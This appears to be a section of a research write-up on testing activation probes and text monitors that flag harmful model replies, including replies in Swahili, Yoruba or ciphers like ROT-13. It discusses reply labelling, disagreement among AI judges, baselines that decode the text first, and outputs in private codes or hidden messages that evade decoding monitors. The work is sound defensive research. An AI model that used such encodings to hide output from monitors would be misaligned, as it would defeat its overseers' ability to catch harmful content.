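### Reading and labelling the replies

The test should run the monitor on the tokens the model generates, with the window and threshold it will use in practice. It should also record when the alarm goes off, because an alarm at the end of a long reply may help a later investigation but comes too late to stop the user from reading the text.

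The labels should describe the decoded reply, which may be harmful, harmless or meaningless. Labelling the request instead would count a monitor as wrong for not flagging the reply when the model refuses a harmful request. It would also miss harmful replies to innocent-looking requests.

Labelling replies takes more work than labelling requests because harmful replies can be rare. In the English experiment in *Latent Safety Probes*, only 49 of Llama's 1,000 replies were unsafe. At that rate, collecting 100 unsafe replies would take about 2,000 requests in each language.

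The judges need checking as well. When the same researchers had three AI judges label replies from a sycophancy test, the average agreement was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two large general-purpose models agreed at 0.80, but a smaller safety classifier disagreed with both. Judges are likely to disagree more about replies in Yoruba or badly written cipher, so native speakers or people with the key should check a sample.

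### Comparing the probe with a monitor that decodes the text

The last comparison is with a monitor that translates or deciphers the reply and then checks it in English. This is easy for ROT-13, because a short program can recover the text perfectly. A probe that catches 80% of harmful replies in ROT-13 may be scientifically interesting, but it has little practical value if a monitor that decodes the text first would catch 95%.

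In principle, the probe can't have more information than the text monitor. Gao points out that a model computes its activations $A$ from its input $O$ by a fixed rule, so once $O$ is known, $A$ adds no information about whether the outcome $Y$ is harmful:

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

In theory, activations add nothing for a text monitor that sees everything the model does and can do unlimited computation. Real monitors have limited computation, and the model may already have done the difficult decoding, so activations can still be useful in practice. In one of Gao's English tests, adding a probe to a monitor that looked only at wording raised the catch rate from 38% to 64%, with both thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms.

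That text monitor was fairly weak, and the choice of baseline can decide the result of a comparison. In *Latent Safety Probes*, probes beat a simple list of refusal phrases by 0.385 in average AUROC. Against the best of several guard models, they led by only 0.018 at recognising harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 at predicting harmful replies. A probe for Swahili should therefore be compared with a good translator followed by a strong English classifier, not with an English classifier applied directly to Swahili text.

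The decoding monitor also needs to see the whole conversation, because the user's request often contains the rule for reading the reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for requests and replies with one that read both together. Attackers then found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. But they found only two weaknesses in the new system, so part of the improvement could be luck.

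Decoding the output first won't work if it uses a code that nobody outside the conversation knows, or hides a message that nobody suspects is there. A probe could help most in these cases, and testers should report them separately from languages and ciphers that ordinary software can decode.

The test should also measure how well a probe and a text classifier work together. In English, Cunningham and colleagues found that their errors were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. If the same is true in Swahili, a probe could be worth running even where translating the output and applying an English classifier works better than the probe alone.
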